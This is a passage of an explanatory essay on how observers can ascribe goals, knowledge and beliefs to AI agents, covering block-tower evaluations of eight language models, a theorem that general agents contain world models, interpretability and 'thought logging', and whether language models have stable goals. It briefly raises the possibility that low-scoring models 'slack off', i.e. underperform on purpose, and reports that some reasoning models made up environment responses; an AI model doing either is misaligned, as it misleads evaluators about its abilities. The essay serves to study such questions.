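- **Plan and execute.** The model also builds the two towers, with a 20% chance that an action goes wrong and a 20% chance that a passage from Wikipedia distracts it.
- **Combined.** The model does all this without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate a model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each step on its own. For the first task, they asked the model only to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder who made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Two random blocks have an average total height of 15 centimetres. If the simulated builder averages 17 and the model averages 16.5, the model's score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

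In March and April 2025, they tested eight models from Google DeepMind (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash), OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Each model did each task 30 times with each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, but the shortfall was too small to be certain. A model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

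These results are old for a fast-moving field. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before they answer, because those models often made up the environment's responses. The method will probably stay useful longer than the scores. It compares what a system does under different conditions, as when Soar was given a hint, so it doesn't infer the system's abilities from the same behaviour they are meant to explain.

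A low score may mean that a model "slacks off", the possibility Everitt and colleagues raise, or that it fails to use a skill it has. A language model that measures carefully when told only to measure may fail to do so during a longer task, much as Soar failed to retrieve a pair of syllables that it had stored. Motivational prompts have only a weak effect, which fits this second explanation slightly better than a lack of will. If so, a low score would indicate limited intelligence by Newell's later definition, and what the model wants would remain an open question.

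*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent's behaviour and examined the model's internal activity. The researchers first checked what the agent was able to do, then varied its surroundings and its goals. Changes that left a task equally difficult did not affect the agent, and it could handle goals that mattered only as steps to other goals. But it was affected by harder tasks and by irrelevant cues that looked like goals. The effect of the irrelevant cues counts against describing the agent by its assigned goal alone, because a robot that wanted only to reach room 12 should ignore a bright sign on another door. The researchers also trained probes, simple programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity, to look for the goal before and after the agent reasoned.

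### What a general agent must know

Goals and knowledge are easier to separate if the observer sets the goals herself. *General agents contain world models* (2025) contains a theorem about agents that can achieve a wide range of goals almost as well as possible. For each goal ψ, such an agent satisfies:

P(τ ⊨ ψ | π, *s*₀) ≥ (1 − δ) × max P(τ ⊨ ψ | π′, *s*₀)

The left side is the probability that the course of events τ achieves the goal when the agent follows its policy π from the starting state *s*₀. The maximum on the right is the highest probability that any policy π′ could reach, and δ is the largest fraction by which the agent may fall short of it. By the theorem, someone can approximately reconstruct how the environment works by giving such an agent goals and recording its choices, without having to look inside it.

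A robot's choices can reveal its estimates. Suppose a lift arrives within a minute on 70% of calls, and the robot can choose between two errands. The first succeeds if the lift arrives within a minute on at least *k* of the next ten calls, and the second succeeds if it does so on fewer than *k*.

| *k* | Chance that the first errand succeeds | Chance that the second succeeds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
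| 7 | 65% | 35% | First |
| 8 | 38% | 62% | Second |

If δ is 0.1, the robot must reach at least 90% of the best possible chance, so it has to make the best choice in both rows. An observer who sees it switch between 7 and 8 can work out that it acts as if the lift were prompt on roughly 64% to 74% of calls, even if it stores no number for the lift. More calls would narrow the range.

The original theorem assumed that the agent never acts randomly and can observe the full state of its environment. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions and showed that less general agents also contain a world model. Acting randomly therefore doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its environment.

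This strengthens Newell's position against the view that knowledge exists only in the observer's description. The agent's success guarantees that its policy contains the information, even if no one has extracted it. *General agents contain world models* also describes a version that recovers the agent's subjective model of the world, which is closer to what Newell meant by knowledge.

But the theorem applies only to agents that do well on many goals. It implies little about a model that builds poor towers from five blocks. It also can't show what an agent wants when nobody has given it a goal, which is often what people worry about in an AI system.

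### Reading beliefs and desires from the inside

Newell's observer could read the program when behaviour left a question open. A language model's program consists largely of billions of learned numbers, so reading it is a research problem. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what AI systems do by their internal mechanisms. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this research should also aim to describe systems by propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. He expects these attitudes to be central to explaining AI, as they are to explaining people.

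Chalmers set researchers the challenge of "thought logging", building a system that records all the relevant attitudes of an AI system over time. At the fork, the robot's log might read: wants the parcel to be in room 12; believes that room 12 is on the left; is 90% sure that the door is open. Researchers could use the log to distinguish this robot from one that wants to reach room 5 and wrongly believes that room 5 is on the left.

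He assessed how well several existing methods could produce such a log. They include probes; sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once; and chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

Newell's theory suggests testing whether the system uses what these methods find. A probe might find the position of room 12 in the network's activity even if nothing later in the network uses that information, and by Newell's account it would then not count as knowledge. To check, researchers would have to change that activity and see whether the robot turns the other way. The log would also miss some attitudes if it listed only separate internal items. The chess program that wanted its queen out early had no component for that desire.

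Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns what behaviour alone can show, so it doesn't rule out looking inside the robot. That could reveal whether the robot compares possible routes or follows a fixed list of turns, but it would still require assumptions. A program that gives room 12 a score of −1 and picks the lowest score behaves the same as one that gives it +1 and picks the highest, and someone has to decide that both want to reach room 12.

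### Do language models have stable beliefs and goals?

Orseau and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues, and Everitt and colleagues all cite Dennett. The reference list of *Agents and Devices* does not include Newell, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite neither Dennett nor Newell. So the older dispute about the observer's role has come back mainly through Dennett's work. The title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) contains the phrase Newell used for the view he rejected.

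A sceptic can argue that language models lack the stability that Newell required of goals. A model may write a poem for one user and debug a program for the next, taking each aim from the user's request. Everitt and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Hong and others found that language models in conversation did not try to accomplish any goal of their own or steer towards a good result over several turns. The 2026 study gives the sceptic some further support, because irrelevant cues could distract its agent.

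One reply is that an observer can still use a short-lived goal to predict behaviour while it lasts. Orseau and colleagues tested a path that headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. An agent model with a single goal predicted the path badly, scoring 92.14 against 64.49 for the device models (lower is better). When they allowed the agent to change its goal occasionally, its score improved to 30.30. MacDermott and colleagues similarly recommend including the instruction when measuring a system that takes its goals from instructions. A changing goal is therefore no objection if the observer can tell when it changes, but she can predict nothing if she has to invent a new goal after every action.

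A sceptic may also say that a language model only computes the next piece of text. Orseau and colleagues answer a similar point about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo's policy network is entirely reactive, since it chooses a move directly from the position without searching ahead. Describing the network as a mechanism takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a good deal of its behaviour. The same answer applies to a language model only where someone can name a goal that predicts its behaviour as well as the goal of winning predicts the network's moves.

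Beliefs are also hard to ascribe when a model's answers conflict. Suppose a model answers that room 12 is on the left, but gives the opposite answer when the user rephrases the question. An observer could credit it with contradictory beliefs, but standard logic would then let her infer anything from them. She could also say that it has no belief about room 12, or that it has one and sometimes fails to retrieve it. Asking the question many times in different words would help her choose. If nine answers in ten agree that the room is on the left, and the model also turns left when it controls the robot, the belief predicts its behaviour well enough to be worth ascribing. If the answers change with the wording of the question, she can predict them better from the wording than from a belief.

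Everitt and colleagues' consistent scores measure how fully a model pursues the goals it receives. They don't settle whether the model's goals are stable, since a model could be equally diligent about a different goal every day. An observer could describe such a model as having one lasting goal, to do what users ask, and treat each request as knowledge about what that goal requires, as with the hospital porter. To test this description, the observer could give the model two conflicting requests, or leave it running with no request.
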